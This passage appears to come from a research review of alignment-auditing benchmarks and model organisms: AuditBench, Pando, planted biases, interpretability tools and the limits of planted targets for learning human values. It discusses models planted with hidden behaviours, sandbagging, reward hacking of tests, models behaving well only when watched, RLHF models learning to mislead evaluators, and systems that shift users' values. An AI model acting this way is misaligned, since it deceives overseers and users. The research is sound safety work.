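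Second, a tool could distract the investigator. With Petri summaries, the investigator asked the model roughly a third as many questions of its own. It identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with plain chat, but its successes on the animal-welfare behaviour fell from 60 to 37. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

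Third, the investigator did not always recognise what the evidence meant. One model writes programs that return the expected test results without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, picked out features related to the format of programming contests, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. The same tool was more useful on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator saw features related to AI governance, asked about policy, and succeeded in eight of 16 attempts, compared with one of 16 using plain chat.

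These results depend partly on the investigator, and a stronger one might use the same evidence better, but the evidence can also be made easier to use. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in about 600 models and trained a single add-on that makes each model describe its own behaviour. They attached the add-on to the AuditBench models, which it had not been trained on, and the investigator succeeded in 59% of attempts. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, so the improvement may be only one percentage point.

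Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to a model with 52 separate habits, trained to exploit flaws in reward models. The add-on brought out 16 of the habits, compared with two without it, but the model never stated the objective behind them. This would be a partial success if scored by individual habits, but a failure if scored by the underlying goal.

False alarms were measured for one behaviour, deliberately performing below one's ability. With the add-on, two models trained to underperform reported something like this behaviour in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that do not underperform deliberately. The difference could help an auditor decide which models to examine more closely, but a single report would be weak evidence that a model is underperforming on purpose.

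An add-on of this kind needs many models with known behaviours to train on. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) created extra examples by averaging the weights of existing models. This raised the rate of correct self-descriptions on AuditBench's Qwen models by 4.7 points.

### A planted rule with an exact answer

In AuditBench, a language model has to judge whether a guess captures the planted behaviour. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) makes the scoring exact by planting a decision tree, a rule that reaches an answer through a series of simple tests. Each model reads ten facts about a case and answers yes or no. The rule uses one to four of these facts.

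For example, a model that decides whether to buy a car might first check whether the engine has more than 200 horsepower. If so, the model buys the car only if it is red, and if not, only if it is blue. The year, brand and other facts make no difference.

The auditor sees ten random cases with the model's answers. GPT-5.1 writes a guess at the rule the model follows, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other cases. The main score is how often these predictions match the model's answers. A second score, F1, compares the facts named in the guessed rule with the facts the true rule uses. It is 100% only if the auditor names all of those facts and no others. If the true rule uses three facts, and the auditor names two of them plus an irrelevant one, F1 is 67%.

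Zhong and colleagues wanted to know whether interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, reveal anything that its text does not. An auditor with such a tool may succeed on a model that would have explained its rule anyway, so they trained some models to explain their real rule, some to give no explanation, and some to confidently give an explanation based on irrelevant facts. They trained 20 models for each combination of three kinds of decision, four tree sizes and three kinds of explanation, for a total of 720.

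The table shows the percentage of held-out answers that the auditor predicted correctly. The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either side.

| Evidence added to the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
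| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any tool that examined its internals. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching helped. Gradients measure how much the model's answer would change if the representation of a fact changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this method.

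The logit lens, which converts activations partway through the network into the words they make more likely, did not help. Which fact the model was reading about accounted for 47% of the variation in its scores. Whether the fact belonged to the rule added only 2%, compared with 56% for relevance patching. So the logit lens could show that a model was processing the car's colour, but not whether the colour affected its decision.

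A simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree, and used only the ten answers, predicted 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of answers correctly in the three conditions. Relevance patching beat it by between 0.2 and 3.1 points. Relevance patching may therefore have helped partly by making up for GPT-5.1's imperfect use of the ten answers, although the program had the advantage of having the rule's form built in.

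The tool's advantage is clearer in the F1 scores. Among models with no explanation, relevance patching reached an F1 of 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the auditor without a tool and 68.0% for the program. An auditor can identify the right facts and still predict badly if it has the wrong cut-off values. With rules that used four facts, relevance patching raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

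Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try to improve the auditor. After 78 experiments over about 25 hours, the agent's best version was only one to two points more accurate than relevance patching.

The models are small, with about two billion parameters, and the auditor cannot choose its questions. An auditor who could change one fact at a time would learn much more from ten answers. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool's failure under such simple conditions is still informative.

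### The same behaviour from different training

In AuditBench, both the results and how strongly the models showed their behaviours varied with the training method. A tool may do better on models trained one way only because they show the behaviour more often. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by adjusting the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

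They planted three harmless behaviours in models with about one billion parameters: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained on conversations, documents or preference pairs, each with and without unrelated data mixed in, which made six recipes. In a seventh, closer to how a real fault might arise, they reran the original preference training of OLMo 2, one of their base models, with some of the data changed to favour the behaviour. This was possible because OLMo 2's training data is public. With repeat runs and other variations, they produced 61 models.

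Most versions of a behaviour showed it at rates within six percentage points of one another, but the rates differed greatly between behaviours. The OLMo models brought up submarines in about 75% to 80% of relevant answers. They favoured Italian food in only 9% to 15%, compared with 3% before training, and stated the false baking facts in 23% to 31%. Only the submarine models would pass the screen used for AuditBench's Qwen models, which required the behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts. Matching the rates makes the recipes comparable, but the preference for Italian food is a weak behaviour, and a tool's failure to detect it should be read with that in mind.

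Szablewski and colleagues tested four tools, all of which compared a model's activations with those of the version before planting:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Activation steering exaggerates whatever the training changed, so that the behaviour may show up in unrelated answers.
- The logit lens turns the change into words.
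- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for differences between the layers of the network.

The training recipe made a large difference to the tools' scores, even among models that showed the behaviour equally often. The realistic recipe gave the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering for nearly every behaviour and both base models. The logit lens, however, detected the preference for Italian food relatively well in the realistically trained model. The ranking of the other recipes varied with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, which suggests that the differences between recipes are not just noise.

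Szablewski and colleagues then trained 96 more models to imitate the first ones. Each student learned from the answers of a teacher built on the other base model. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in their students. The figure was 6.0% for students of teachers that had learned from preference pairs after their normal training, lower than the 10.8% for the realistic recipe. The students might be harder to read because they saw only the teacher's answers, which mixed the behaviour with ordinary writing, and not the unnatural text that had planted it.

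This fits an earlier finding by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared the activations of 33 model organisms with those of the original models on the first few words of random web pages. The differences pointed to the training topic even when the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false baking facts, the differences translated into words such as "culinary". An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only question the model.

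Minder and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to whatever all the training examples have in common. They found that mixing in unrelated data mostly removed the traces. However, mixing does not always make the test harder. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues found that it made the behaviour harder to identify in two, easier in two and about as hard in four.

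Szablewski and colleagues also ran activation oracles and the logit lens without a comparison to the original model, and both generally did worse. An auditor of a new commercial model may likewise have no version known to lack the fault.

### Damage done by the planting

Training a model on one narrow behaviour can also damage its other abilities. Arcadia Alignment found that AuditBench's Qwen model trained to defer to users produced properly formed reasoning 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model. Most of the model organisms it tested followed instructions less well and made less consistent choices between outcomes.

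An AuditBench author replied that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably explains the broken reasoning, and that their core results come from Llama. Another commenter objected that many of the other drops were small or expected in models trained to behave oddly, but agreed that the drops matter for building harder auditing tests.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose that researchers validate a planted model against three criteria:

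1. The model shows the behaviour when it should and not otherwise. If the planted behaviour is to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, the experimenter also tests the same cases with male patients.
2. It keeps its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.
3. Its reasoning and activations look natural. For reasoning, a language model sees examples from the original and the trained model, then guesses which one wrote a new passage. If it is right only half the time, the two are indistinguishable. For activations, the experimenter applies Minder and colleagues' comparison and counts how many of the resulting words relate to the planted behaviour.

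Wang and colleagues applied these criteria to 80 of Pando's models that had no explanation training. The models' conversation scores were 86% of the original model's. Their reasoning was recognisable, with the judge picking the right model about 77% of the time (a naturalness score of 47%). When the researchers replanted the same rules using preference pairs, most of the damage disappeared.

The damage can affect an audit directly. One released Pando model, trained to answer with a single word, gave no reason when asked to explain its choice, but the retrained version gave one. Wang and colleagues also ran Pando's audit on both the released and retrained models. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

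Across 19 of the Lottery models, they also found that the logit lens recovered more about the behaviour in models with better general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and better conversational ability (0.61). These are correlations, so something else about the training might explain both the damage to these abilities and the logit lens's failure.

To test the criteria on a more realistic fault, Wang and colleagues planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B. One was the arthritis bias, another was recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third was recommending low-intensity medication for Asian patients. They trained many versions with different recipes and audited the 163 that showed their bias reliably enough.

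The link between how much ability a model had kept and how well an audit worked depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). The auditor's success using conversation alone correlated strongly with how often a model mentioned the bias in its own reasoning (0.79).

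Wang and colleagues recommend preference pairs over imitation, because in their medical models these preserved between 10 and 17 percentage points more of the original accuracy. They also recommend moving the trained model partway back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

If training changed a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, then keeping a fraction q = 0.8 of that change gives 0.58. In one model with the age bias, the biased choices were about as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, while medical accuracy improved and the reasoning became more natural. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak for the test.

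They advise against mixing in ordinary chat data, which Minder and colleagues suggested as a remedy for telltale traces in a model's activations. The medical models had almost no such traces to remove, and mixing gave their reasoning the style of the added conversations.

Other researchers have begun to run similar checks. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports the general abilities and consistency of preferences of models trained to perform badly on purpose on hard vulnerabilities. It also reports that even the original model could not find these vulnerabilities reliably, which is a problem because an auditor cannot recover knowledge that the model never had.

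### When realism hides a behaviour and when it exposes one

Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often made a planted behaviour harder to detect, while Wang and colleagues found that a less damaged model could make it easier. These findings are compatible because planting a behaviour can have two side effects, both of which are weaker in a more realistic model. It can leave traces of the training data, such as leaked passages or a constant shift in activations, which help an auditor, and it can damage the model's ability to explain itself or represent ideas clearly, which hinders one.

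The net effect should then depend on the tool. Steering with activation differences uses the traces directly, so it should work less well when they disappear. The logit lens may depend more on intact representations, which would fit its better results on undamaged models and its success with the realistically trained Italian-food model. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study varied traces and damage separately. It also doesn't explain why less damaged models revealed more about one medical bias and less about another.

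Until someone separates these effects, testing on one kind of model organism is a weak basis for choosing an auditing tool. A tool that wins only on document-trained models may just be good at finding the training documents. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several recipes, matching the strength of the behaviour across them and reporting it. Their imitation models are a relatively easy way to add hard cases, and Wang and colleagues' checks can show whether a case is hard only because the model is damaged.

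### Behaviours that nobody planted

A tool can also be tested on a behaviour that nobody planted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes a tool that trains a small, random fraction of a model's parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has a hidden form of the behaviour should learn it more easily than one that does not. The tool distinguished the seven AuditBench models that had passed the screening from ordinary Qwen 3 14B, using examples only loosely related to their planted behaviours.

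The researchers then tried it on Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes falsely states that it has run a program. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that bring this out, but none that make the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable parameters, the false statements reached 64% of their level under full training, while lashing out and recommending hard drugs stayed at zero.

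The auditor has to suspect a behaviour before writing examples of it, so the tool can only test suspicions the auditor already has. The answer key is also weaker than a planted one. The search showed that the model makes the false statements, but it found no angry answers, and the model may still give some that the search missed.

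## From an artificial target to human values

Results on planted targets matter for alignment only if they also say something about human values. The argument that they do runs as follows:

1. The method recovers planted targets.
2. Human values resemble planted targets in the respects that affect recovery.
3. So the method would recover human values.

Experiments can show that a method recovers planted targets, for a certain range of targets and a certain sense of recovery. Adding more targets of the same kind doesn't show that human values resemble those targets in the ways that matter. The resemblance doesn't have to be complete. A reward for counting facts has little in common with anyone's values, but it could still be a fair test if the method received evidence about both in the same way.

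Learning human values could differ from learning a planted target in five ways. People may have no settled values on a question, or may disagree with one another. The learner may be unable to represent their values. The people giving feedback may not know or see enough to report what they want. People's values may also change while the system acts on them.

### Whether there is a settled target

A simulated teacher has a reward for every outcome before anyone asks about it, but people often answer questions they have no opinion about. Survey researchers have studied such answers, called non-attitudes, since the 1960s.

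Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for non-attitudes in two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, one person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. In one constructed case, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model. The reply could be seen as either balanced or evasive. These percentages cover only inconsistent ratings, and in about 80% of the near-identical pairs from PRISM, the two ratings differed by less than 15 points.

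Purely random non-attitudes would do limited damage. Someone who picks between two answers at random chooses each half the time, so a Bradley–Terry learner gives both answers equal scores. But in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the inconsistency was systematic. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

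This means that the "human" label on nearly one prompt in five depends on whose answers the developer counts as preferences, a question that doesn't arise in a test with a simulated teacher. The remaining raters may still be wrong, since a person can apply a bad rule consistently, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

People with real opinions change their answers too. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, and they did so more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

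A simulated teacher could easily flip its labels at that rate, but this would not reproduce the different causes of the changes. Some participants came to rely on fewer factors over time, while others seemed to vary at random. A later answer may deserve more weight if the person has thought the matter over, and less if the person is tired. The experimenter knows which of a simulated teacher's answers is the mistake, but can't tell this for a person from the choices alone.

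### One target or many

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward to them. Suppose 70% of users get 2 points of value from answer A and none from B, while 30% get 10 points from B and none from A. The average value is then 1.4 points for A and 3 for B. If each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second almost always picks B, so A wins about 62% of all comparisons. The fitted reward is about half a point higher for A, although B is 1.6 points better on average.

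More comparisons would not correct this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. Once a user is nearly certain to choose one answer over another, a stronger preference barely changes the count.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by dividing the best achievable average value by the average value a method delivers, in the worst case. They call this ratio distortion, and in the example it is 3/1.4, or about 2.1. Values are scaled from 0 to 1, and β sets how reliably users choose the better answer. They prove that if each user gives one comparison, any method's worst-case distortion is at least about β/2. At β = 10, which matches the example, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth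 of the best achievable average.

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head votes, comes close to this limit, but the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with β when the policy has to stay near its starting point. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how often real users disagree in such damaging ways.

A test with a single planted reward can't detect the problem. If one teacher had produced the 62% figure, A really would be better by half a point, and the method would pass. An experimenter can plant a different reward in each teacher, but then has to decide what the method should recover. Gölz and colleagues choose the average. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) objects to treating any single reward as the target when people with different backgrounds find different answers acceptable.

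### Whether the learner can represent the target

Planted targets are often simple enough for the learner to represent exactly, or come from a network much like the learner. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can happen when the learner cannot represent the target exactly.

In their example, three answers have planted rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has only one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely. Making the first answer more likely always makes the second less likely, so no setting of θ can match all three rewards.

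Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers. A Bradley–Terry teacher prefers the first 73% of the time. With β = 1, DPO matches this rate by moving θ to about 1.

| Answer | Planted reward | Probability before | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| Second | 3 | 33% | 9% |
| Third | 1 | 33% | 24% |

The best answer becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85, even though the data were unlimited and the teacher made only the kinds of errors the learner assumed. Training a separate reward model first avoids this particular failure, because that model can represent all three rewards even though the policy can't.

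A language model has billions of adjustable numbers but far more possible answers, so similar conflicts can arise. The example doesn't show how often they do. No one knows how complex a representation of human values would have to be, so the size of this difference is hard to estimate.

### What the teacher knows and sees

Most simulated teachers compute their answers from a complete record of what happened, whereas people judge what they think happened. In an early robot experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes believed that a simulated hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

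Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recount this case and propose that a learner should interpret feedback as a response to what the evaluator believed. One of their examples is code with security flaws. In a simplified version with two features, working code adds 3 points and a security flaw subtracts 5.

| Program | What it contains | What the evaluator believes | Rating |
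|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working code | Working code | 3 |
| 2 | Working code with a subtle flaw | Working code | 3 |
| 3 | Working code with an obvious flaw | Working code with a flaw | −2 |

A learner might have only the ratings for programs 1 and 2. If it assumes that the evaluator noticed everything, it infers that flaws don't matter to the evaluator. If it instead knows what the evaluator believed, it infers that the ratings contain no information about how much flaws matter. Any value for flaws would then fit the ratings, including a positive one, so the learner could end up rewarding flaws.

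Program 3 resolves this for the learner that models beliefs, which can now infer that the penalty for a flaw is 5 points. The other learner has one rating that implies a penalty of 0 and another that implies a penalty of 5, so a least-squares fit gives 2.5. The evaluator still misjudges program 2, but this no longer affects the first learner's estimate, because that learner accounts for the mistake.

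The remedy depends on knowing what people believe, and Lang and Forré offer only a preliminary proposal for estimating this with large pretrained models. An approximate account may still help. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the learned reward, but in its experiments the reward error fell consistently as that model improved.

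Training can also make evaluators' mistakes more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people checking their answers and programs, so part of the apparent improvement was not real. The weak-supervisor experiments come closest to testing this because their supervisors actually lack knowledge, but grading the experiments still requires someone who knows the answers.

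### Targets that move

A planted reward normally stays fixed while the policy trains. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when the system can change the reward. In their example, an AI system can expose a person named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates this exposure at −100 at first, but once he believes the theories, he rates further exposure at +100.

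If each round is scored by Bob's ratings at the time, a system that keeps exposing him to the theories collects −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 points over ten rounds. This is the highest-scoring policy whenever there are more than two rounds, although Bob didn't want it at first. Scoring every round by his initial ratings avoids the problem here, but if Bob already believes the theories when training starts, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing them to him indefinitely.

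Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which ratings should count. Each either rewards influence most people would object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. They also note that the same numbers could describe a change most people would welcome, so the mathematics can't determine which version of Bob is the right target.

There is some evidence that chatbots can change people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. Their ratings moved 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations in the intended direction, and two weeks later the shift was 1.0 to 2.1. Conversations with a neutral chatbot had no such effect. The study is small, and it tests deliberate persuasion rather than ordinary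 use.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. A method that recovered users' approval perfectly would therefore learn to favour such conversations. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential for harm because they usually couldn't observe what users did next.

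*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that a score based on expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that serves people from one that has changed what they want. This problem doesn't arise with a fixed planted reward, because the system can't change the target.

### From a model to a deployed system

Even a model that had learned the right values would reach people as part of a larger system. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, describe two medical services built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other first makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies. The services behave differently, but any test of the model alone gives both the same score.

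They also reviewed what 16 benchmarks measure and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it. This matters for the problem of mistaken evaluators because people who can't check an answer can't give reliable feedback on it.

In a further test of three leading models, instructions designed to help users verify answers raised one model's score for this to the maximum and left another's unchanged. So a developer can't account for the surrounding system by adding a fixed amount to a model's score. This limits what any test of a model by itself can show, including one with a planted target, though such a test can still be useful.

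### Why failure counts for more than success

Zhong and colleagues, who built Pando, accept that its planted decision trees are less realistic than the behaviours auditors worry about. They argue that the results are still informative, because a tool that performs poorly in such favourable conditions is unlikely to work well in a real audit. Good performance on Pando is much weaker evidence about real audits, since a tool may depend on the conditions that made the test easy.

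Passing an easy planted test can be much weaker evidence than failing it. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30% of candidate methods would work on human values, and that 95% of those and 70% of the rest pass the test. A pass then raises the chance that a method would work from 30% to only 37%, while a failure lowers it to 7%.

The few direct checks of transfer are consistent with caution about success on artificial targets. Rankings of methods often carried over from simulated to human teachers, but scores did not. A weak-to-strong method that did well on small models gave no measurable gain in a production trial.

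The argument from failure also has a weakness, because the planting itself may have caused the failure. This objection is serious, since Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens often recovers less from a model organism when planting has damaged its general abilities.

Few experimenters have checked for such damage. Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier papers. All of them reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four fully reported whether the model had kept its general knowledge, and none fully reported its conversational ability.

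In the invented example, suppose damage lowers the pass rate of the methods that would work from 95% to 75%. A failure then reduces the chance that a method would work only from 30% to 26%, so it is very weak evidence against the method.

### Making a test harder one difference at a time

One way to account for damage caused by planting the target is to change a single feature of the test and compare results. If the planting damages every model equally, any difference in the results must come from the feature that changed. Zhong and colleagues did this by varying whether a model explains its rule truthfully, falsely or not at all.

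They also prove that a tool for accessing a model's internals can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2). Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool adds about the model's answers beyond what the auditor already has from the recorded answers and the explanation. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already gives the whole rule, I is zero and even a perfect tool can't help. A benchmark made up only of honest models would therefore make good and bad tools look alike.

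Teaching a model to explain itself takes extra training, which may change the damage, so Pando doesn't hold everything else constant. The differences between training recipes suggest that an experimenter would have to check the models in each condition separately.

The same approach could bring planted targets closer to human values:

| Difference | Change to the test |
|---|---|
| No settled opinion | On some questions, let the wording alone decide the teacher's answer |
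| Many targets | Plant different rewards in different teachers |
| Hard to represent | Make the target more complex than the learner |
| Limited knowledge | Hide part of the outcome from the teacher |
| Changing target | Let the policy's actions alter the planted reward |

Success on a harder test is stronger evidence that a method would work. In the invented example, if 80% of the methods that would work pass the test and only 20% of the others do, a pass raises the chance that a method would work from 30% to 63%.

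Several of these changes require the experimenter to decide a question of values before grading, such as whether Bob's earlier or later ratings count. The differences may also interact, so a method that passes five separate tests could still fail when a teacher is both mistaken and open to influence. Finally, the tests can include only the differences that someone has noticed.

### Measuring progress on artificial targets

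Researchers disagree about how far to organise their work around such tests. Marks (2025) argues for doing so in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. People who design training algorithms have agreed measures of progress, while alignment researchers mostly have to argue about which approaches are working and defer to a few prominent figures. Marks proposes measuring an auditing tool by how much it improves an AI investigator's success on a standard set of audits. Sheshadri and colleagues have since built a shared benchmark of this kind, AuditBench.

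Marks also warns against relying only on model organisms, because researchers might then develop techniques that work on nothing else. One suggested safeguard is to test auditors on faults discovered after a model's release, such as the excessive flattery by a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. This test shows whether an auditor finds the known faults, but the model may have others that nobody has found.

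Richard Ngo replied to Marks that a bad measure is worse than none, because it teaches junior researchers to raise a score instead of understanding the problem. Marks agreed but thought this measure could become a good one. In other replies, Ryan Greenblatt worried that the test models would differ too much from dangerous ones. Current models are poor at hiding their aims, so simply questioning them works well, but this may not work on dangerous models. Fabien Roger thought most of the value lay in building models on which existing methods fail completely, and much less in small improvements to an investigator's success rate.

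One researcher who led the building of a testbed with seven model organisms judged them too artificial for the results to transfer even to the leading models of the time. Five of the seven were meant to behave well only when they believed that developers were watching. Most of the tasks simply told the model whether it was being monitored, and the behaviour often didn't carry over from one task to another.

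The same researcher became more optimistic about testbeds in general after finding that the project's main concepts could be measured precisely. They recommended using more capable models, more realistic tasks and hundreds of varied organisms. Variety would make it less likely that a method works only because of a quirk of one model, but it would not help with anything all the organisms share, such as having had their behaviour planted.
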